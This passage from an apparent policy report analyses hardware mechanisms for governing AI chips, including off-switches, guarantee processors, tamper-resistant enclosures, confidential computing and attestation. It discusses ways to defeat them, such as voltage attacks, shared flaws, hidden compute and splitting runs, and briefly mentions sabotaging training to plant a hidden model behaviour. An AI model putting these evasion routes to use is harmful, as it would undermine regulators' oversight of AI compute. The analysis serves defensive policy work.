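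To test the meter, the regulator could issue short licences of 10^12 cycles, which last about ten minutes at 1.7 GHz. Testers would run many kinds of workload, measure the time and clock speed with their own instruments, and confirm that the chip halts when the licence runs out. A workload that runs much longer than its licence allows would reveal a gap in the checks.

The trial should also test how often licensing wrongly stops honest owners' chips. With 100,000 chips on 18-day licences, an error in one of every 10,000 renewals would wrongly stop about 200 chips a year. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 consecutive renewals without an error. The regulator should also use the trial to rehearse recovering from a lost key on a few hundred machines, including restoring the backup and installing firmware with a new public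 key on chips that have already halted.

In the last test, specialists from outside the chip maker attack the chips in their own laboratory, with as much time as they want. Petrie suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, could run a bug bounty, similar to its $20 million competition in AI and cybersecurity. He would also consider relaxing export controls on the chips if nobody finds a serious flaw, but that should depend on how hard people have looked. Besides a list of flaws, the regulator should ask how much the specialists would have to spend on each additional chip once they had a working method. If that is less than a smuggler gains from an unlocked chip, attacking many chips would be profitable, and the regulator should not approve any export that would be unsafe without the firmware.

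## Building the mechanism into hardware

An attacker who owns the chip can take it apart, however well the firmware is written. In a firmware licensing scheme, one security processor checks the signatures, so an attacker only has to fool that processor. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the voltage attack mentioned earlier is the most common way to do this. Repeating the signature check is a common defence, but no update can add it to the read-only code that starts NVIDIA's recent chips. Attackers with physical access can also defeat the current isolated areas that confidential computing relies on, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes.

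A firmware or software update can't add a sensor, a shield or a second processor. Two designs build the mechanism into the hardware. Embedded off-switches spread the check over thousands of places on the chip, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put it in one processor sealed in an enclosure.

### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes scattering thousands of copies of a small circuit, called a security block, across the chip. Each block contains:

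- a random-number generator, which needs about 70 transistors;
- a circuit that checks signatures, by far the largest part at about 9,000 logic gates;
- the regulator's public key, wired permanently into the circuit;
- a counter that holds the block's usage allowance;
- a small piece of the chip's ordinary logic, which works only while the allowance is above zero.

The ordinary logic can be very simple, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address, as long as the chip can't work without it.

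Authorisation works as in the request version of firmware licensing, except that each block generates its own random number and needs its own licence. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the numbers for the owner to send to the regulator, then passes the licences to the blocks. Each operation uses up some of a block's allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of logic, and the chip's results come out wrong. The controller and the network don't need special protection because neither can forge a licence, though either could lose one.

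This requires far more signatures than the firmware version. The paper assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. Ordinary servers could handle this load, but a regulator would prefer to keep the signing key in a few well-guarded devices. The numbers leaving each chip total roughly 10 kilobytes per request. Operators of isolated sites may object even to that, because stolen information is easy to hide in random-looking data.

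At four transistors per gate, a block needs a little under 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of its area. Ansari doubts that blocks can stay this small once designers add defences against voltage attacks and against reading secrets from a chip's power use. The main design doesn't need the second defence, because its blocks hold only a public key. It would still need the voltage defences, but even if they made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would occupy about 2% of the chip.

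The paper gives no estimate of power use. The signature circuit could be off except when a licence arrives, so average power use is probably small, though the counters would have to run constantly. Engineering may cost more than the silicon. Designers would have to fit the blocks into a layout with tight timing limits, then confirm that every route through the chip passes through several blocks. If they missed a route, an attacker could rewrite a workload to use only that route.

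The paper reports no prototype or simulation. The closest published simulation is in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, where Ma and Forzani (2026) modelled an A100 with controls that slow the chip by restricting its fast on-chip memory. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The controls needed fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits), and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

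In the simulation, shrinking one level of cache greatly slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, but barely affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Adding delay to the same cache greatly slowed the writing stage and barely affected the reading stage. Blocks that guard only one kind of function might therefore leave some workloads almost unaffected. Ma and Forzani assume that attackers cannot alter the chip's circuits, so their results don't show whether a laboratory could remove the controls.

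### How much the redundancy helps

Suppose an attacker has a 0.999 chance of defeating any one block, gets one try at each, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of defeating all *n* blocks is 0.999^*n*, which is 0.37 for 1,000 blocks and 0.007 for 5,000. With 5,000 blocks, the attacker would have to attack about 150 chips on average for each one unlocked.

A voltage attack can leave the chip intact, so the attacker may get more than one try. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore proposes detectors that reset the allowance when they sense such an attack. Cutting or rewiring circuits is riskier because a slip could damage the chip, especially if the designers put the security transistors right beside the ordinary logic. The features on leading AI chips are also smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

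The calculation also assumes that one surviving block makes the chip useless. The paper is inconsistent about this, stating in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating most of them is enough. With 5,000 blocks, an average of five survive the attack. If the attacker can work around up to ten surviving blocks, the chance of getting a usable chip rises from 0.007 to about 0.99. Chips already tolerate some defects. Hopper GPUs, for example, can switch off a faulty memory channel, so designers would have to choose logic that the chip cannot bypass.

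Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the blocks are copies of one design. They would all share any mistake in the signature circuit. They would also share a random-number generator that becomes predictable at low voltage, which might let an owner reuse old licences. The table adds an invented 5% chance that the attacker finds a flaw shared by every block.

| Blocks | Chance that all fall if independent | Chance with a possible shared flaw |
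| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.050 |

Beyond about 5,000 blocks, adding more improves security very little, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. A stolen licence key has the same effect as a shared flaw.

Petrie's remedy is to mix several kinds of block on each chip. Some would replace the random number with a counter, and others would replace public-key signatures with a secret key shared with the regulator. If three kinds each had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 8,000. But the blocks would share a designer and a factory, so their flaws might be related. Blocks with counters might also share a high-voltage supply for writing to memory, which an attacker could try to disable.

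Another kind of block uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must include 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After five years, an attacker who had kept every licence would know about half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a new licence. The paper estimates that this would take a year, with one-second delays built in. That seems too optimistic, because some requests will by chance be mostly for bits the attacker knows. If the block makes a new request after every wrong guess, the attacker would need about 1.8 million tries on average, or roughly six weeks at two seconds each.

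### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the hardware alternative, in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small auxiliary processor, called the guarantee processor in later papers. This processor would be open source so that governments that distrust each other could all inspect it, and simple enough to make inspection realistic.

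The guarantee processor's position determines which data it can monitor. In the strongest arrangement, called an interlock, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip have to pass through it, so nobody has to trust the chip's own records of its work. But the closer the interlock is to the chip, the faster it has to be. *Technical Options* estimates the computing power needed to encrypt each connection on an H100 as a share of the chip's own.

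| Connection | Data rate | Cost of encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip's main memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

Dedicated circuits might do this more efficiently. The network card is the easiest place for an outside company to put an interlock, but it doesn't handle traffic between GPUs over NVLink. The card could also read the GPU's memory, though a skilled attacker might falsify those readings in transit.

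The guarantee processor can enforce rules as well as report. It could stop the chip from running without a current licence or away from an approved landmark. It could also cap the number of chips working together, or block the chip if the owner hasn't installed an update for, say, three months. A designer could require several governments to sign any change to the rules.

Limiting the size of a training run is harder, because thousands of chips share the work and exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. *Technical Options* therefore proposes that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the list along with the data. The counts then add up to the correct total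 of 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still get around a limit on operations per run by saving a partly trained model and loading it back as new data. The paper suggests delaying outside data unless an auditor has approved it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10^27 in stages would need more than two years.

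The mechanism cannot enforce some rules, no matter where the processor is located. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation is the same whether the model's owner intends to repair the holes or exploit them.

### From added parts to custom circuits

Host software and firmware can run early versions of these checks on existing chips, with the weaknesses described earlier. The next step up is to add a guarantee processor, which a manufacturer could put on a card in a spare slot or build into a replacement for the network card or the module that manages the server. The management module is the easiest to replace, but the main flow of data bypasses it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. An attacker may also be able to disconnect any added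 part from the AI chip, so one enclosure needs to surround both.

The most secure version puts the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself. The signals between the two processors then never leave the chip, and nobody can divert chips from the factory before the guarantee processor is added. This version needs the chip maker's full cooperation.

### Detecting a break-in and reacting to it

Whether an enclosure has to react to tampering depends on what the owner has promised. If the aim is to verify what chips have done, and inspectors can visit them, seals and cameras that reveal a break-in afterwards may be enough. If the aim is to limit what chips will do in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker reaches the guarantee processor, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught can break the seal.

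One kind of enclosure has a fine conducting mesh in its walls and measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody drills through it. Another kind monitors radio signals inside the enclosure. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes earlier work that used the signal between two antennas inside a full-size server to detect needles less than a millimetre thick. Owners could add such a system to existing servers, but *Technical Options* notes that the tests so far had used only metal probes.

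When the sensors detect an attack, the chip can erase its device key so that it can't sign false reports, and erase stored data to protect the customer. A smuggler could still compute with the chip unless it needs the erased information to start. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the GPU needs to boot, as some commercial security modules already do. *Technical Options* considers more drastic methods, including a surge from a capacitor and a material called nanothermite that would burn the chip's surface. Of the methods it considers, the most practical for a new chip may be antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently. Designers could scatter thousands of them across the chip so that connecting them ruins it.

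Tamper sensors need power while the chip is unplugged, so the enclosure needs a battery. If the chip does nothing when the battery runs down, an attacker can wait until then to open the enclosure, but if the chip is designed to destroy itself, its owner could lose it by leaving it in storage too long. An enclosure can avoid the battery by deriving a secret key from the physical properties of its walls, because drilling changes the walls and destroys the key. But reading the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. If the key protects only the chip's firmware, one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock every chip.

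AI chips are also hard to seal. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall to cool it. Sealing a whole rack makes cooling easier, but hardware fails often enough to make this difficult too. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,000 H100s, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs could have up to about eleven hardware interruptions a year. A restart would fix some, and spare GPUs inside the rack could cover others, but each time a technician opens the enclosure, an attacker has an opportunity to tamper with the hardware.

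The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. *Technical Options* counts four such devices on sale with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard, and reports no known public break of any of them. Researchers have broken an older IBM device. According to the paper, states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though it could not estimate the cost of defeating each one.

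### The aim of deployment by 2027

*Technical Options* set 2027 as its target because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might use that equipment well beyond 2030. It estimated that chips with the mechanism built into their circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. Even if a manufacturer had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, that would have happened between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The 2027 target was therefore realistic only for firmware or added parts, which by the paper's estimate could take two to four years if they were easy to integrate.

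The paper proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for developing the enclosure, the processor and the software total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of integrating them. It suggested that data-centre owners might accept a cost increase of roughly 1 to 2%, or about 5% if regulations required the system. These percentages are upper limits for designers to aim for, since nobody yet knows what a finished version would cost.

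Developers have made some progress on the parts. The team behind the 2024 design was building a demonstration unit from standard components for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, though the unit wasn't meant to be fully secure. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware and claims in a hiring notice by jonathan h that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to chips. NVIDIA has removed one obstacle, which was that its earlier confidential computing didn't cover work shared by several GPUs. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections across a rack of 72 GPUs.

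Encrypted connections don't make a rack tamper-proof, and the main components are still missing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no tamper-evident way to record how people use them. In April 2026 Ansari still rated both the off-switch and the guarantee processor as needing research and development. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed programme to develop the technology. Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

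### Which version stops which adversary

In this table, "shown" means someone has demonstrated the result on a real device, or it follows directly from how a product on sale works. "Argued" means the result rests on reasoning about a design. The hardware column assumes a well-built version of either design.

| Adversary | Host software | Firmware | Firmware with tamper evidence | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
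| Thief or small reseller | Fails, because the owner can remove it (shown) | Works until somebody shares a crack (argued) | Same as firmware (argued) | Works (argued) |
| Smuggling network | Fails (shown) | Adds cost, but one flaw can unlock many devices (shown on gaming cards) | Same as firmware once chips leave the site (argued) | Makes bulk unlocking expensive (argued) |
| Cloud firm hiding its customers | Produces records only if the firm keeps it running (shown) | Limits chips, but doesn't identify customers (argued) | Also reveals tampering (argued) | Can also limit workloads (argued) |
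| State that fears exposure | Weak against falsified records (argued) | Open to secret physical attack (argued) | Makes large-scale tampering risky (argued), though some old seals failed (shown) | Makes secret tampering harder still (argued) |
| State acting openly | Fails (shown) | Probably fails (argued) | Gives warning, then fails (argued) | Slows the state by an unknown amount (argued) |
| Insider with a signing key | Fails (argued) | Fails on every chip that accepts the key (argued) | Fails (argued) | Fails unless the design requires several keys (argued) |

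Moving the mechanism from firmware to hardware helps most against a smuggling network, because the smugglers might then have to do laboratory work on every chip instead of using an attack that anyone can download. It helps much less against a cloud firm that hides its customers, so a regulator mainly worried about such firms would do better to spend the money on checking who rents the chips.

### How hardware can fail

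The off-switch wires the regulator's public key into every block so that no one can change it. If the private key is stolen or lost, the maker can't replace the public key, although it could in firmware. This makes requiring several keys more important in hardware than in firmware. The guarantee processor can accept new rules and repairs, but its enclosure and first start-up code can't be updated.

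O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips last only about three years, so attackers would have to start again with each generation if the maker fixes the old flaws. The maker can only fix flaws it knows about, so a regulator could look for secret unlocking by buying supposedly locked chips on the black market and checking whether they still compute.

The mechanism may also stop chips belonging to honest owners. Redundancy makes this more likely, because one faulty block can spoil a chip's results. If each block had a one-in-ten-million chance of failing in a year, 10,000 blocks would stop about one chip in a thousand annually. Data centres already cope with more failures than that. A false alarm in a self-destructing enclosure is worse, because the chips can't be repaired. At the resale price used earlier, about $48,000 per chip, one false alarm in a 72-GPU rack would destroy about $3.5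 million worth of chips. A first version could instead erase its keys and lock, so that the maker could inspect the rack and restore it. False alarms would probably cluster after rough shipping or a cooling failure, and a test fleet should go through both before anyone enables permanent destruction.

An attacker might also try to set off the destruction. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and their response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message over the network could trigger them.

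Attackers could also compromise a chip before it is finished. A government that helps to design an enclosure might leave it vulnerable to one particular laser, or a factory might alter the circuits. Inspectors can take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. A single sample could reveal an alteration made to every chip, if the inspectors recognise it. If only 1% of chips are altered, they would have to destroy about 230, as in the earlier example of missing chips. *Technical Options* also suggests running three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer, though one compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the chip.

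Finally, building the mechanism into new hardware doesn't change chips that people already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few guarantees or none. If NVIDIA's installed computing power kept growing about 2.3-fold a year, as it was in 2025, chips sold before a changeover would make up 43% of the total after one year and 8% after three. But this growth wouldn't reduce the number of old chips, and the smuggled ones would still work. A country with its own chip factories could also keep making chips without the mechanism.

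For old chips in known buildings, inspectors could monitor the building instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every cable in and out of a data centre that record a fingerprint of all the data, so that an auditor can later demand the original and check it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* would add enclosures, sensors and surprise inspections to stop data from leaving by hidden routes, with parts estimated to cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. That estimate came from three weeks of research and assumes a guarded site. These defences would not help with old chips in a building that inspectors haven't found.

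## What hardware versions protect: chips, model weights and workloads

Enclosures and off-switches raise the price of every chip, and few data-centre owners would pay extra just to help a government catch smugglers. But the same hardware can also benefit owners by making stolen chips hard to sell, hiding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from the people who run the building, and revealing when someone has altered a workload. NVIDIA already sells some of this protection. Hardened hardware matters most where an attacker has physical access to the machine.

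### Making stolen chips worth less

Fortune (2026) reports that recorded cargo thefts fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, while the average value of a theft rose from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000. These figures cover all kinds of goods. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, told Fortune that servers and semiconductors are increasingly attractive targets.

The best evidence that a lock would deter thieves comes from phones. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which makes a stolen iPhone useless to the thief. Between January 2013 and December 2014, iPhone thefts in New York fell by 25% and robberies of all mobile phones by 16%, according to SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of “kill switch”*. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed. Some thieves also switched targets. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing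 Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products, which then had no such lock, went up.

The same could happen with AI chips. Thieves who know which generations have a lock would look for older ones, so the first locked chips would protect their own buyers but might increase theft from owners of Hopper chips. Thieves could also still sell a locked server's memory and ordinary processors. Stolen servers are already harder to sell than stolen phones because buyers spending millions usually ask for proof of ownership, according to TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves*. A lock would therefore add the most protection in markets where buyers don't ask for proof, such as the one for smuggled chips.

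How much value a lock removes depends on the cost of breaking it. If the attack in the earlier example, which needs $15,000 of laboratory work per chip, also ruins one chip in ten, a chip that sells for $48,000 unlocked is worth about $28,200 locked (nine-tenths of $48,000, minus $15,000). The broker in Epoch's list faced a manufacturer's price of about $37,500 per chip, so a smuggler like him would lose money. A thief, who paid nothing, could still make up to $28,200 per chip, although a small thief would have to share it with whoever owned the laboratory.

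### What confidential computing encrypts

Someone who rents a GPU normally has to trust the data centre's operator, who can read whatever is in the server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need for that trust. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, it works roughly as follows on NVIDIA's current chips.

1. The server's main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor isolates and encrypts. The operator never holds the keys. The processor needs a special feature for this, which recent Intel and AMD server chips have.
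2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret session key.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report on what they have loaded. A verifier compares the reports with the values it expects.
4. If they match, a key server releases the key to the model's weights, which the developer has supplied as an encrypted file.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and leaves them in an area of memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them internally.

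Prompts and answers travel between the processor and GPU in the same encrypted form. Each message has a tag that depends on its contents and on a running count of messages, so decryption fails if somebody alters a message or resends an old one. The GPU closes its hardware debugging port and gives the server's management controller only basic health readings.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
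| --- | --- | --- |
| Main processor's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection from processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connections between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| GPU's own memory | Closed to outside access, but not encrypted | Sources differ |

Memory encryption matters for physical attacks. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell adds it, but NVIDIA's white paper does not clearly describe it. A buyer who depends on memory encryption should ask NVIDIA about it.

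Research in 2025 and 2026 found that people with physical access to a machine can defeat confidential computing on current processors. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) expects states to be able to do so.

### What it costs in speed

| Chips and workload | Slowdown | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One H100, answering prompts | 15 to 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
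| One B200, standard software | 35 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, corrected software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four or eight B200s, long answers | 1.5 to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server, answering prompts | 1 to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). They ran two small language models on a rented H100 with confidential mode on and off. They report speed gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided by the slower speed. Dividing by the speed with confidential mode off gives the actual losses, which are about 15% and 17.5%. The first word of an answer also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive with confidential mode on. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first.

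Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain why the performance numbers vary so much. In confidential mode, the processor needs about 15.7 microseconds to send the GPU one instruction, compared with 3.45 normally. In a stripped-down test, each step of generating text took about 180 instructions, and sending them separately made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step and sent it as a single instruction, it took only 4% longer. Engineers can therefore fix most of the loss on one GPU in software.

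But better software can't eliminate the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. This overhead is small when a model writes long answers, although it reached about 14% for short ones. Encryption also slows training, because the chips constantly exchange results.

In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance based on its own test, but its table shows losses of 1 to 7.5%, averaging just under 4%. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting small losses, but Asad and Grunseid's results for running models are similar.

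None of these tests covers frontier training, which uses thousands of chips in many servers. On the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct path between the network card and the GPU's memory, so data moving between servers takes a slower route through the main processor. They did not measure the slowdown. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, which should help, but a frontier developer should not rely on the 13% figure.

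### Protecting model weights and training data

Encryption is most useful against a hacker who has taken over the server's software, or a curious or bribed employee of the operator. Normally either could copy the weights from memory, but in confidential mode they should get only encrypted data.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a design of this kind in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Only a small program called a loader handles decrypted weights. It accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build server has signed. Most of the software that serves the model runs outside the loader, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. Anthropic described this as early research and said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines.

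The same method can protect training data, but with the larger slowdown. In both cases it protects only the copy inside the confidential area, so a thief could still get everything from a readable backup on another server. NVIDIA also does not claim to protect against flaws in the code that runs the model, applications that record customers' data, or a corrupt administrator at the key server.

Companies already use confidential computing by choice. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Apple, which uses it for its cloud AI service, and a partnership between Dell and SpaceXAI, which uses it to protect models on customers' own premises. A customer such as a bank can then keep its data in its own building, and NVIDIA says the model's developer keeps exclusive control of the weights.

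But the customer, who is not supposed to read the weights, then has physical control of the machine, and NVIDIA does not claim to protect against physical attacks. A bank is unlikely to build a laboratory to steal a model, but a state might. A high cost per chip would not deter it much, because breaking into one machine could yield a complete copy of the model. An enclosure that erases the keys when opened would therefore add more security here than almost anywhere else. Until such enclosures exist for AI chips, the developer has to decide whose buildings it trusts. To defend against the most capable states, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends purpose-built facilities with restricted physical access and one-way data links.

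### Detecting altered firmware and sabotage

An intruder might change a training program so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, or a cloud company might secretly run a cheaper model than the customer is paying for. Attestation can expose both, because the customer's work starts only if the GPU's firmware and a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software match the approved versions.

In an essay for the Institute for Progress, Ammann and Dalrymple go further and imagine hardware that confirms a whole training run matches the developer's specification. Current chips fall short of this because their reports mostly describe what the machine loaded at start-up. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine later may leave the report unchanged.

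The fingerprint can also leave things out. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap. If a setting that controls logging isn't part of the fingerprint, an operator can change it and still pass every check. Many systems also compress a model while loading it, so a fingerprint of the weights taken before compression doesn't prove which weights the GPU used.

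Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved code is safe. If a malicious engineer gets a change approved, or someone poisons the training data before it arrives, the report will still correctly show that the approved program ran. A developer worried about insiders should put at least as much effort into reviewing code and data as into the hardware.

### Proving facts about a workload

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company tested whether its new model can help people make biological weapons. The company doesn't want to hand over the model, and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions. Both could send encrypted files to a confidential virtual machine running a program that each side has inspected. The program would run the test, then sign a statement containing the score and a fingerprint of the weights. If the company later attests that its public service uses weights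 with the same fingerprint, the regulator knows that the public model is the one that was tested.

The company would have to check that the test's results can't leak the weights, and would probably allow only a score to leave the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that relies on mathematics instead of the hardware, but Gloria Z says they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

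Proving the size of a training run is harder because the regulator also has to know about work that the owner doesn't report. An owner can report honestly on one virtual machine while a second one on the same server does something else. Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the owner hides 1% of this capacity, the hidden part performs 10^17 operations a second and reaches 10^24 operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Hiding 1% would therefore defeat that limit. It would hardly weaken a rule set at 10^26 operations, a threshold that the US government once used for reporting, because reaching it would take about 32 years.

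An owner can also split a run between several clusters or cloud companies, or add pointless calculations to disguise what kind of work the chips are doing. O'Gara and colleagues describe an easier way around limits on cluster size. Two groups of chips that appear separate could train one model together if a few compromised devices passed the combined results between them. Because the attacker would have to break only those few devices, making each chip hard to break helps much less, and network equipment at the edge of a cluster needs the strongest protection.

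### Who would pay and who would resist

| Protection | Who wants it | Who might resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock that the owner controls | Owners and insurers | Hardly anyone |
| Lock that a regulator controls | Exporting governments | Owners, who could lose the use of their chips |
| Encrypted weights and data | Developers and cloud customers | Operators, if they have to absorb the slowdown |
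| Evidence of tampering with a workload | Developers and cloud customers | Operators who cut corners |
| Proof of a workload's size or type | Regulators, and developers who want to be believed | Developers worried about their secrets |
| Proof of location | Exporting governments and some exporters | Anyone planning to resell |

The same circuits can lock a chip for its owner or for a regulator, so the disagreement is about who controls the lock. Owners would probably welcome being able to disable a stolen chip, but they would worry about a chip that stops working when a government declines to renew a licence.

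Ammann and Dalrymple argue that companies won't develop verification hardware on their own, and ask for a public programme of about $30 million over three years. Gloria Z is more hopeful, because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use confidential computing to convince customers that nobody can read their data. Both can be right, because customers will pay for encryption and attestation that protect them from the operator, but have no similar reason to pay for an enclosure that stops them from tampering with a regulator's meter. A government that wants such an enclosure will have to fund it, require it or offer something in return.

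Regulators can build on the commercial features. NVIDIA's attestation system began in confidential computing, and its new uses include fleet monitoring, according to the company's summary of its June 2026 talk at the Confidential Computing Summit. But Aarne and Petrie warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that commercial designs are usually too weak for rival states to trust. Chip makers hurry to release products, and most buyers can't judge how secure a chip is, so the market doesn't reward good security as much as it should.

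A cloud company that mostly answers prompts could accept a 3% loss of speed. If the 13% slowdown held at scale, a 90-day training run would take nearly 12 days longer, and a developer in a close race would object to that even if it wanted the protection.

### Whether verification would make wider exports safe

Officials lose track of chips after export, so they restrict whole countries. CNAS says these restrictions affect many harmless customers. Ammann and Dalrymple think broad exports would become feasible if chips had verification and tamper protection and were sold with models that run only on those chips.

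A simple calculation shows how good the mechanism would have to be. Suppose a country exports N chips to risky destinations and smugglers divert a share d of them. It then allows E more chips and puts a mechanism that stops a share s of diversion on all of them. The number diverted goes from Nd to (N + E)d(1 − s), which is no worse than before if

s ≥ E / (N + E)

Doubling exports is safe by this measure if the mechanism stops at least half of all diversion. For a tenfold increase, it must stop at least 90%. New destinations may also be riskier, which is often why they faced restrictions. If chips sent there are three times as likely to be diverted as chips sent to existing destinations, the mechanism must stop at least 75% of diversion for doubling exports to be safe.

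These targets look achievable against the smugglers seen so far. CNAS describes one who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. A weekly location check would have revealed the move soon after it happened, and expiring licences would have stopped the chips from working.

The mechanism could fail on every chip at once. In the last example, if somebody published a working crack, s would drop from 75% towards zero and smugglers could divert four times as many chips as they could before exports grew. A government can stop new sales but can't recall chips already sold, so it should expand exports in stages, each small enough that it could tolerate the mechanism failing completely.

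The calculation also holds only if the problem is diversion. If the government is worried about what the lawful buyer will do, knowing the chip's location doesn't help, and the buyer may be a state with a laboratory that can tamper with the chip. O'Gara and colleagues claim more modestly that reliable location checks could spare additional countries from new controls. On present evidence that claim is convincing, at least for countries where smuggling is the main worry. The case for selling to a determined rival is weak until someone has built tamper-resistant chips and tested them against serious attacks.

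### What these mechanisms do not reach

Chips made elsewhere and chips already sold remain the obvious gaps in coverage. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies search for hidden ones. They accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt this would matter much for controlling the most powerful models.

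That depends on how long a small hidden stock of chips remains too weak to train a dangerous model. CNAS points out that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed to reach a given level of capability. A stock that is too weak this year might be enough a few years later, even if its owner never adds a chip. The register would therefore delay a particular danger without removing it.

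Remote rental is the hardest gap to close with technology. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, according to CNAS, and the company may pass a cloud provider's checks on new customers. The chips it rents would then pass every location, licence and firmware check.

Confidential computing can make this worse, because encrypting a customer's work to hide it from the operator also prevents the operator from noticing suspicious work. Gloria Z suggests putting safety filters and logging inside the confidential area, where they could check each request without showing it to the operator. This could work when customers use a model that the provider has installed. Customers who rent bare GPUs bring their own software and have no reason to include a filter, so the provider would have to require one in the contract, or governments in their rules on remote access.

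## Writing the requirement and answering the fear of backdoors

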